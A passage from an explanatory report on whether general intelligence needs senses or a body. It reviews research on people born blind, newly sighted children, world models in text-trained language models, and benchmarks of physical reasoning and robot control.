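| Feature | Correlation between the blind and sighted groups' sorting | Consistency of sighted people's labels (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
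| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The two groups disagreed most about colour, even though it was the easiest feature to describe, which is the reverse of what the obvious explanation predicts. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have wings and feathers, but not what colour they are.

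The participants' mistakes support this explanation. Asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of the sighted group chose the parrot, while 63% of the blind group chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants thought hippos had fur, as most land mammals do. The blind group's inferences were sometimes more accurate than what the sighted group had learned by looking. Sharks have scales too fine to see easily. When asked about them, 55% of the blind group said scales, while 75% of the sighted group said skin.

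The colour result has two other possible explanations. The first is Locke's: blind people have touched round and long things, so they can understand a description of a shape, but they have no experience of colour to connect with colour words. Kim and colleagues couldn't fully rule this out. If Locke was right, the blind participants' good knowledge of shape depended partly on touch, which a text-only model lacks. The second is that sighted people seldom mention the colours of animals. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence for this, but a published reply used film subtitles to argue that sighted people's language doesn't help blind people learn typical animal colours.

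Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, then studied colour more closely, with 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, according to Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books. They also made similar judgments about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as green gems used for power. Nobody could have memorised those answers, so this is the best evidence that blind people reason about colour and don't just repeat facts about it. Marina Bedny, the senior author, told the National Eye Institute, in *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), that people learn to understand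 colour in depth from conversation better than they learn arbitrary colour facts from it.

People can also infer appearance from what an object is for. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and having many colours would help only one object in each pair serve its purpose. Blind participants' estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Both groups gave more colours to the objects that benefited from them. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are usually for children and that colours grab a child's attention,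 while a sighted participant said that the ones at home were colourful. A text-only version of GPT-4 gave estimates that were similar to people's but not identical.

Other research emphasizes what blind people miss. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. It concludes that blind people's knowledge of vision remains limited. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people silently acted out the meanings of words. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle, but just as often for objects they could handle. Touch therefore seems to provide detail that language doesn't.

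The samples are small, and Kim and colleagues recruited the blind participants in their animal study at a convention of the National Federation of the Blind. These participants averaged 15.5 years of education, so they may know more than most. Still, the pattern is fairly consistent across the studies. People born blind learn through language much of what can be inferred from an object's category or purpose, but language is less reliable for arbitrary details. This is good evidence that a mind can understand much about the visible world without seeing it, but weaker evidence about a mind that has never touched anything.

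### Gaining sight after years without it

Knowledge from touch might transfer directly to another sense. In 1688, William Molyneux asked Locke whether a person born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise them by sight alone if he became able to see. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* explains that, on the standard reading, the question is whether vision and touch share a spatial structure. If they do, the person should recognise the shapes without first having to learn how felt shapes look.

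Richard Held, who had also run the kitten experiment, tested this with colleagues in 2011. They studied five children in India, aged 8 to 17, who had been almost completely blind from birth because of cataracts or clouded corneas. Within two days of surgery, each child examined a simple three-dimensional shape and then chose the same shape from a pair. They were right 98% of the time using only touch and 92% using only sight. When they felt the first shape and had to pick it out by sight, they averaged 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

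The researchers could retest three of the five. Their scores had improved considerably without any training between tests, in one case after only five days. By then, they succeeded about 80% of the time in recognising by sight an object they had touched, according to Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See*.

Whether this answers Molyneux is disputed. Schwenkler (2012), in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, objected that the patients may not yet have seen the objects well enough to form adequate visual representations of their shapes. They scored high when they used only sight, but they could have matched two views of an object by simple features such as the number of lines, a possibility that *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux’s Question Empirically* also describes. If so, their failure to match touch to sight may have come from poor vision rather than a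 missing link between the senses.

In *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, Maimon, Netzer and colleagues (2023) studied children in Ethiopia. Two boys, aged 11 and 13, had been born with cataracts in both eyes. Each matched a felt shape to a seen one in 9 out of 10 trials, a score that guessing would produce only about 1% of the time. But the researchers tested them four to six days after surgery, so they could have learned how touch relates to sight by then. A third boy, born with a cataract in one eye, got 6 out of 10, which is consistent with guessing.

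The two boys also tried to spot the odd one out among six geometric figures, such as a triangle among four-sided shapes. They averaged 53%, while guessing would give about 17%. Two girls who had grown up with normal sight and had recently lost it in one eye averaged 38%. With only two children in each group, the difference means little, but the boys' score suggests that people can acquire some sense of geometry without vision. The boys had handled objects for years, so that sense could have come from touch.

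If a machine's understanding carried over as quickly, developers might be able to add cameras late in development with little effort. But these children had years of touch to build on and a brain that evolved to combine the senses. A model that knows shapes only from text might need far more visual experience than they did.

### From one missing sense to none

Some clearly intelligent people can't see, some can't hear, and some can't move normally, but it doesn't follow that a mind could do without all three abilities. Kim and colleagues point out that people learn about the world from several redundant sources. Losing one source often does little damage because the others remain, so we can't learn from such cases what would happen without any of them.

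Touch is the hardest sense to rule out as a requirement for intelligence. Keller had it, as did the people born blind and the children with cataracts. Ian Waterman lost touch and proprioception below the neck at 19, after an infection, and taught himself to walk again by watching his limbs. But he could see, and like Hawking he had grown up with the abilities he later lost. Intelligence plausibly doesn't require any single sense, but the evidence that it can develop without touch is weaker than the evidence that it can develop without sight.

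All these people also had an evolved human brain, which a language model lacks. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that the occipital lobe, which mainly handles vision in sighted people, responds to language in people born blind. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that their brains still have networks specialised for living things. Evolution may have supplied some of that organisation, although experience through language and the other senses could also have produced it.

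They also had other people to learn from. Sullivan could choose a word to match what Keller was feeling at that moment, and children born blind grow up talking with people who share their surroundings and can correct them. In pretraining, a model is trained on records of such conversations but doesn't take part in them.

The human evidence supports removing human-level vision or dexterity from a definition of AGI, since people can be generally intelligent without one or the other. It doesn't show whether a system that has only text could be generally intelligent. Nobody could ethically raise a child without any sensory contact to find out. Training a model on text alone is a more practical test, but the model would also lack an evolved brain, so if it failed, the missing senses might not be the reason.

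## Experiments on what models learn about the world from text

Developers have trained many language models on text alone. Researchers can read every number inside such a model, change some of them and run it again, which they can't do with a person. Most of these experiments look for a world model, an internal representation of how things are arranged and how they change. A language model without one may only have learned which words tend to follow which.

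### How to look for a world model

A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers called activations. To find out whether the activations contain some fact, researchers train a probe, a second and much simpler program that tries to predict the fact from them. The most common kind is linear:

prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, and researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to fit examples with known answers. For example, they might fit a probe to the latitudes of some cities and test it on others. If it predicts the latitudes of the new cities well, the activations contain information about latitude. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the answer itself.

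A probe can show that a model's activations contain a description of a situation, but not that the model uses it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that a probe may be able to read several different descriptions from the same activations, and probing doesn't show which one the model uses.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe detects by changing the model's activations so that the probe detects a different fact, then letting the model continue. If the output changes to fit the new fact, the model was using that information, at least for that task.

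Researchers can also test a model's behaviour on new cases, much as one might close a road to see whether a driver finds another way. This is the best test of whether the model's knowledge carries over to unfamiliar situations. But a model can pass without an accurate internal map if the new cases resemble its training data, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to that map.

### Colours, places and board games

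Some of the early evidence concerns colour. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, compared the distances between text-only models' representations of colour words with how different the colours look to people. The two corresponded better than chance would predict, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. The researchers didn't expect a perfect match, because people also use colour words for purposes other than naming colours. Like the people born blind in Kim and colleagues' studies, the models had learned something about how colours relate without seeing any.

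In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fitted linear probes to Meta's Llama 2 models and recovered the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines. That is impressive for models trained only on text, but writing is full of facts about which towns are near each other, and knowing where cities are is a small part of understanding space.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or that there was a board. They could read the state of each square from the model's activations using a probe. When they edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves became legal for the edited board, even if no real game could produce that board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe was enough if it was trained to distinguish "my piece"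 from "my opponent's piece" instead of black from white. So a probe can fail because researchers describe the board differently from how the model represents it.

Later behavioural tests were less encouraging. In 2024, Vafa and others trained models on directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always gave valid directions, but the street map implied by their answers contained streets that don't exist, and they navigated much worse when the researchers forced detours. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites this fragility and says language models are often "reactive rather than truly predictive".

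### Comparing models' concepts with people's

Everyday concepts have no correct answer to check a model against, as a board or a street map does, so researchers compare models with people instead. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* sensibly proposes that if text-only models and grounded ones show no measurable difference in their concepts, there is little reason to think grounding matters to those concepts.

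In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences across about 4,442 words. They used two published sets of human ratings. In the first, 829 people rated words on seven features that don't directly concern the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. In the second, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what each word refers to through six senses, including awareness of the body's internal state, and through actions with five parts of the body.

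The researchers gave four models the same instructions as the people and ran each model four times. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images. Because people's ratings differ, the researchers used the agreement between pairs of people as a benchmark. The table shows the number of features on which each model met this benchmark, meaning there was no good evidence that the model agreed with individual people less than they agreed with each other.

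| Kind of feature | Features tested | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Sensory | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Motor | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Across all four models, there were 16 matches out of 28 for non-sensorimotor features, 4 out of 24 for sensory features and 2 out of 20 for motor features. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), covered only the two OpenAI models. Their average ratings for pleasantness each had a correlation above 0.90 with people's, but for actions with the foot or leg, the correlations were 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

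Xu and colleagues also compared how similar the words were to each other for models and for people. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for example, but people consider pasta closer to noodles once they take taste and appearance into account. Agreement with people was again best for non-sensorimotor features, but the two model families differed in where it fell. For the OpenAI models, agreement was only 0.13 standard deviations lower on sensory features than on non-sensorimotor ones, then a further 1.58 lower on motor features. For the Google models, it dropped sharply on sensory features and was not significantly worse on motor features. The overall decline from non-sensorimotor to sensory to motor features is therefore partly an average of two different patterns.

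To test whether images helped, the researchers measured how closely people's ratings of each feature tracked their ratings of how visual things are. The models that had learned from images improved most on the features closest to vision. A feature's closeness to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 26% between PaLM and Gemini. In the 2023 version, the correlation between the models' and people's ratings of how visual things are rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) take the results as evidence that vision adds something language lacks, and suggest testing hearing and smell the same way.

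However, OpenAI made many other changes between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 besides adding images, and outsiders don't know all of them. The taste ratings suggest that something else also helped. People's ratings of taste have almost no correlation with their ratings of vision (0.01), so training on images shouldn't help much with taste. Yet GPT-3.5's agreement with individuals on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below the human benchmark, and GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. Gemini was trained on images and video and still fell well short of the benchmark on vision.

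A low score is also hard to interpret. A model asked how much it experiences a flower by smelling could truthfully answer "not at all", so to score well it has to predict what people would say. It may have learned a lot about how flowers smell and still misjudge how people use a five-point scale. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes research in which additional training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's ratings. That training didn't give the model a sense of smell, so part of the gap may come from how models turn what they have learned into ratings. But the human ratings came from people who can smell, so they may have supplied information missing from the original training text.

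All four of these models are now old. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 newer ones, including frontier models, by asking them to list the properties of abstract concepts. People given this task often mention bodily sensations, emotions and other people. The models' lists differed greatly and consistently from people's. The researchers also searched inside Google's Gemma models with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, and found some features related to the senses, internal states and social life. So the models seem to contain some of this information but don't use it as people do when listing properties. Even so, a system that leaves bodily sensations out of its account of "justice" may still reason about justice perfectly well.

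### Learning to see from text

Xu and colleagues had to work with models whose training they couldn't control. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained their own, which makes it much easier to tell what text contributes. Their experiments had four steps:

1. Pretrain a language model on text alone.
2. Connect it to a vision encoder, a separate network that turns pictures into numbers, and train the connection on 1 million captioned images.
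3. Train the combined system to follow instructions, using about 2 million examples with images and 1.5 million without.
4. Test it on 16 sets of questions about images.

When the last three steps stay the same, differences in scores should come from the text used in the first step. The models had between 340 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and most experiments used models with 3 billion.

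More text generally led to better answers about images, but the kind of text mattered too. Code, mathematics and academic writing helped with questions that require reasoning, such as counting objects or judging how they are arranged. These benefits continued until such text made up about 75% of the total. Small amounts of text describing how things look also helped, but adding more made little difference. The best mixture contained about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description.

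Han and colleagues conclude that text teaches reasoning that a model can apply to pictures, while perception depends more on the vision encoder and training with images. When they repeated the test with three encoders, reasoning text improved the reasoning scores with all three, but the perception results varied by encoder. Removing the perception examples from the third step reduced performance most on reading charts and text in images.

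The effects are small, though. Across the mixtures the researchers tried, average scores ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%, and every run used the same random seed, so it is hard to know how much of that difference is chance. In a larger test, using models with 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), their balanced mixture scored 38.6% and a mixture chosen for language scored 37.3%. When they asked models to explain their answers, pretraining only on code doubled the share of logically sound explanations, but only from 4.5% to 9.5%. They also found that models can sometimes answer questions about an image from the wording alone, so part of the improvement may be better guessing.

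The experiments are still relevant to timelines because, if most of what a system needs for visual reasoning comes from text, developers can add vision late with fairly little extra training, and the visual part of physical understanding won't delay AGI by much. Some visual training is still necessary, since the vision encoder had already learned from a large collection of images. The tests also used only still pictures, so they don't show whether text prepares a model to understand movement.

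### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance r between them. Newton's law also applies to falling apples and to problems Kepler never considered. Vafa and colleagues used this history to test whether a model that learns to predict also learns the explanation.

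One experiment trained a transformer, the same basic design that language models use, on the coordinates of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It therefore tests learning by predicting the next item in a sequence and doesn't directly test what text contains. The model predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planet hadn't moved.

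The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. To find out what law the predictions implied, the researchers used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different laws, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none resembled Newton's. A comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

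This comparison may seem unfair because the comparison program received the planet's mass directly, while the transformer could hardly have inferred it from the coordinates, since a light planet's orbit barely depends on its own mass. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by training another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses and showing it two of the correct answers for each system, but the implied law was still wrong.

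The researchers also tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each received a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The masses don't change within a solar system, so a model that used Newton's law would have had only one constant to estimate. Most of the predictions were poor. These models can recite the law, but the prompt didn't identify the values they had to predict as forces, so they may not have recognised the problem. The test was small, and newer models might do better.

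In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit model had failed. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. Before training, the model represented neighbouring bins no more similarly than distant ones, so it had to learn which positions were close together, and it did so only roughly. A linear probe for position had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and inside the model a circular orbit looked like four blurred clouds. Because the model couldn't measure distance well, it had little chance of discovering the law of gravity, which depends on distance.

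In a simpler problem, Liu and colleagues measured how the quality of this internal map depended on the number of bins V and the amount of training data D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

With twice as many bins, the model needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. It did better when it received the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins, with random noise added during training to keep small errors from building up. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had.

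To get from Kepler to Newton, they limited how far back the model could look. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's next position is roughly

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is its acceleration. A model that sees a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. One that sees only the last two positions can't, and the only thing it still needs is the acceleration, which comes from the force. Liu and colleagues report that models with this restriction did form internal representations of Newtonian force.

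Transformers can therefore learn something like Newton's law, and the earlier failure came partly from how the researchers presented the data. But Liu and colleagues knew which law they were looking for and chose restrictions that suited it. In Chollet's terms, they supplied a prior. This prior is much weaker than the law itself, but a developer who doesn't yet know the law may not know which restrictions to choose.

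### World models or collections of heuristics

Some researchers think models mostly learn heuristics, rules of thumb that each work in a limited range of situations. In 2024, one group concluded that the Othello model had learned many separate rules, each concerning a small part of the board. Another group found that language models do arithmetic in much the same way.

Vafa and colleagues' own Othello experiment supports this view. They assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board position, trained a model on 100 examples and looked at how it labelled new games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a model that represents the board should give those sequences the same label. Two scores measure this, and 1 is perfect on both:

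- R-IB measures how consistently the model gives the same label to games that reach the same board.
- D-IB measures how well it avoids treating different boards as if they were the same.

After learning to play legal Othello moves 99.9% of the time, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. An identical network without that pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. The pretrained model was especially likely to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. Models trained to draw the board often made mistakes that didn't affect which moves were legal.

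Heuristics explain these results well, along with the taxi model's trouble with detours and the five laws of gravity. They explain Li and colleagues' intervention less well, because editing one square changed the predicted moves correctly even on impossible boards. Pretraining also helped the transformer with some new questions about the board. It judged whether black or white had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% without pretraining, so it had clearly learned something general about the board. The maps of cities and colours fit either account, because a probe can find information in a model without showing how the model uses it.

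The two views are easier to reconcile than they seem. Training rewards a model for predicting what comes next, so it encourages the model to represent any fact that affects the prediction and little else. The result could be a partial world model, accurate where predicting the training data depended on it and patchy elsewhere. This would also help explain why Xu and colleagues found that models do badly on motor features. They suggest this is partly because people seldom describe their movements in writing, so predicting text rarely depends on knowing what a torso does.

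A model's failure to find Newton's law is also a poor measure of human-level physical understanding. Kepler predicted orbits without it, and people catch balls without knowing any equations. People rely on heuristics too. Vafa and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a deep explanation, but much weaker evidence about whether a model understands its surroundings as well as an ordinary person does.

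### What text and images leave out

Models seem to learn much of what people know about the world from text, including where places are, how colours relate and how pleasant things are. They also seem to learn from text how to reason about a picture once another system has turned it into numbers. Training on images adds detail about appearance and seems to improve related knowledge, such as how things feel to the touch. Neither text nor images have been shown to teach models what people learn by moving their bodies, which is where Xu and colleagues found the weakest agreement between models and people.

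Part of the reason may be that both are records of what other people did. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) explains the difference between observing and acting by using a formula for what happens next:

P(sₜ₊₁ | do(aₜ), sₜ)

This is the probability of the next state, given the present state and an action the system takes. A model that has seen many videos of people putting on coats shortly before snow falls could predict snow from coats quite well. But handing out coats won't make it snow, and trying it would quickly reveal the mistake. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* favours systems that take actions as an input, but concedes that even these may learn false causes if they only watch. More video won't necessarily solve the problem.

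Software agents gain experience of acting without a body when they run and correct their own code. It is unknown whether what they learn about causes in software would help them with physical objects such as cups and doors, and none of these experiments tests this. Spiegel predicts in The Gradient that combining text, images and other modalities won't produce sensorimotor reasoning or motion planning in the near term. Xu and colleagues' results are compatible with that prediction but don't confirm it, because rating how much people use their hands to experience a cup is a very different task from picking one up.

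## Tests of physical reasoning and robot control

To pick up a cup, a robot's controller must locate the cup, predict how the gripper will affect it, and then move. Researchers have tested AI models on each of these abilities and have given people some of the same tests. The results bear on a middle position in the dispute about bodies, which is that a model trained without a body could operate any robot at least as well as a person could by remote control. If that is right, AGI could require physical skill but not training on robots, and the physical requirement might delay it very little.

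### Judging whether an event is possible

Psychologists learn what babies expect of objects by showing them possible and impossible events and timing how long they look. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method for AI, using 1,416 simulated videos of about ten seconds each. Every video follows or breaks one of four rules: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their form, move along continuous paths and don't pass through each other. In one scene, a rolling ball should change course when it hits a brick obstacle, but roll straight on if the obstacle isn't there. Because the same motion is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, a model can't do well just by learning which motions look odd.

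People judged 96.4% of the videos correctly, while guessing would give 50%. The best model, Meta's V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5%, and the best language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%. The test conditions weren't quite equal. Three people rated each video after watching ten examples of physically possible events, and the researchers used the majority answer. The language models saw no such examples, but the researchers reported each model's best result from several runs. These differences could hardly explain the 39-point gap between people and the best model.

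V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting hidden parts of a video. It predicts a numerical representation of what is missing, which spares it from having to get every pixel right. Researchers treat a large prediction error as a sign that an event has violated the model's expectations:

S = d(p(c), t)

Here c represents the frames the model has seen, p(c) is its prediction of what follows, t represents what actually followed, and d is the distance between p(c) and t. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested whether a large S indicates a physically impossible event. In its simulations, a ball fell towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping was normal over the platform but impossible over the gap. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped than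 when it kept falling, whether there was a platform or a gap. A cut-off chosen using separate clips flagged about 69% of the possible events as impossible.

V-JEPA 2 may contain physical knowledge that its prediction error doesn't reveal. Hristov and colleagues trained a probe on its activations that distinguished possible from impossible events in *IntPhys 2* with 58% accuracy. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) tested a wider range of video models and reported accuracies of roughly 55% to 68%, depending on the model and the physical rule. These results are better than chance but far below human accuracy. None of these studies tested a frontier language model from 2026, so the current gap between those models and people is uncertain.

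### Reasoning about space

VSI-Bench has over 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor scenes, according to *Spatial Understanding from Videos* (2025). Some require a number, such as the size of a room, and a close answer earns partial credit. Others are multiple choice, such as choosing which way to turn on a route through the building. The human scores in the table come from *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025), and the scores for two general models of 2025 come from *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (2026).

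| Task | People | GPT-5 (chat version) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 94.3 | 52.4 | 48.2 |
| Distance in metres | 47.0 | 36.6 | 35.6 |
| Object size | 60.4 | 68.0 | 71.3 |
| Room size | 45.9 | 55.5 | 51.7 |
| Which object is closer | 94.7 | 49.9 | 58.9 |
| Relative direction | 95.8 | 47.4 | 42.4 |
| Route planning | 95.8 | 33.0 | 46.8 |
| Order of appearance | 100.0 | 49.8 | 66.7 |
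| Average | 79.2 | 49.1 | 52.7 |

People average only 79.2 because they are poor at estimating sizes and distances, and both models beat them on object and room size. On the four multiple-choice tasks (the last four in the table), people average 97 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 54. A model could therefore come close to the overall human average while still being unable to find its way around a flat.

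Specialised training has raised the average a lot. *SpatialMind* (2026) reports 72.3 for a model with about 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. However, *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) tested a broader set of spatial tasks and found that specialised models improved on only some skills. People scored 87.8% on its tasks, while the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 61.0% by answering in text.

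*Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 500 spatial questions. Astra scored 71.8%, slightly below the 74.2% scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the previous year. It correctly answered more than 90% of the questions about depth, height and relative position, but only 27% of those about distance. Without a human score on the same questions, we can't tell how far the models still are from human performance, but the results give little sign that general progress over the past year has closed the gap.

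### Predicting what happens next

Physics-IQ tests whether a video model can continue a recording of a real experiment. In examples from *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (2026), the model must predict how a line of dominoes falls when a rubber duck is in the middle, or how a pillow reacts to a kettlebell and to a sheet of paper. The researchers filmed each of the 66 experiments twice from three angles. The model receives a written description and either the start of the recording or a single image from it, then generates the next five seconds.

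Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found serious flaws in the test. About a third of the descriptions were unclear, and some were wrong. One said that a tennis ball rolls towards a rubber duck but didn't give any idea of its speed, so neither a person nor a model could know what would happen. The researchers corrected the descriptions, removed irrelevant movement from the recordings and changed the score for each video to

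s = ¼ [min(1, r₀/v₀) + min(1, v₁/r₁) + min(1, v₂/r₂) + min(1, v₃/r₃)]

The values v₁ to v₃ measure how well the movement in the generated video overlaps with the movement in the real one. v₁ compares where the movement happens, v₂ compares where and when it happens, and v₃ compares how much there is. The value v₀ is the pixel difference between the two videos. Each r is the same measurement for two real recordings of the same experiment. For example, if a generated video has an overlap of 0.3 and the two real recordings have an overlap of 0.6, the model gets half marks for that measure.

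Six video models scored between about 25 and 35 out of 100 in 2026, with xAI's Grok Imagine Video scoring highest. A score of 100 means that a video matches the real experiment as closely as a repeat of the experiment does. It doesn't represent human performance, and most people couldn't draw the next five seconds of a splash either. The test also penalises physically possible outcomes that differ from the real one. Commercial models' results may change over time. With the original descriptions, OpenAI's Sora 2 scored about 41 in a single run in October 2025 but about 16 in April 2026.

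In *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the errors to how developers use a model. They made generated videos more plausible by using V-JEPA 2 to choose among candidates. This suggests that a poor video doesn't always reflect a lack of physical knowledge.

A robot also needs to predict the effects of its own actions. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested this in one part of *Claude plays robotics*, a study for Anthropic, whose Claude models were among those compared. Language models received a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write all the commands for a simulated robot dog in advance, without a camera. Most did badly at first but improved with practice, and Claude Mythos Preview did well after a single practice run. On a longer course, neither it nor Claude Opus 4.7 ever succeeded,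 even after 20 practice runs. The models had learned one sequence of movements, but not yet how to plan in general.

A model may not need to predict everything itself if it can run a simulator. *PhysMent* (2026) let language models run one while answering physics questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 29.5% to 66.7% when it could use the simulator for up to 20 rounds. The main difficulty was using the simulator precisely over several steps, more than the physics.

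### Controlling a robot

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly testing the middle position, because people and models operated the same robot with the same tools. The robot was small and wheeled, with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. The operator could drive it a set distance, turn it, take a photo, look at a map, send the robot to a point on the map and exchange messages with people. The robot's own software handled the motors and obstacle avoidance. The three human operators used these tools through a web page and didn't know the building or the tasks beforehand.

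| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Identify the bag with butter in it | 100% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wait until someone confirms the pickup | 67% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 100% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
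| Complete the whole delivery | 100% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Average | 95% | 40% | 37% | 27% |

Noticing an absence and waiting for confirmation are partly social skills. Even without those two tasks, people average 100% and Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 55%. The study was small, with five trials per model on each task, one robot and one building. Claude's 60% for route planning was mostly luck, because it kept choosing points in a straight line through the walls until the robot happened to drift round a corner.

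All these models are from 2025, and later ones are better at some robot tasks. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.7 with a real robot dog. On its own, the model completed four tasks in under ten minutes, including connecting to the dog's camera and writing a program to control the dog. The faster of two human teams had taken three hours with help from an older Claude model. But Opus 4.7 couldn't get the dog to knock a beach ball back to its starting place. After some practice, people managed this with a hand-held controller by watching the ball and correcting each mistake, but they also failed when they had to write a program to do it. It is therefore unfair to compare the model with people using the controller, since nobody tested the model that way.

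### Three ways to acquire the skill

V-JEPA 2's developers trained it on over a million hours of internet video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings (*From Generation to Simulation*, 2026). From the robot recordings, the model learned how a robot's actions change the camera's view. To move an object, it receives a picture of the goal, predicts the results of possible actions and chooses the one that should bring the scene closest to that picture. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that robots controlled by the model reached for objects, grasped them and put them down in two labs that weren't in its training data. The model took about 16 seconds to choose each action, compared with about 4 minutes for a system that generated video of each possible outcome.

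V-JEPA 2 can control a robot arm despite scoring only 57.5% on *IntPhys 2*, which tests whether a model can tell possible events from impossible ones. That ability may matter less for grasping a cup than it seems to, so the tests don't form a strict sequence in which each ability depends on the one before.

Another approach starts with a language model that can process images and trains it on recordings of robots until it can output movements. Researchers call the result a vision-language-action model. Examples include Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and the models of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Their advantages are speed and practised skill, but training them requires robot data, which is much scarcer than text or video. More robot training doesn't automatically improve judgment. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained further for reasoning about robots, did worse on Butter-Bench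 than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro.

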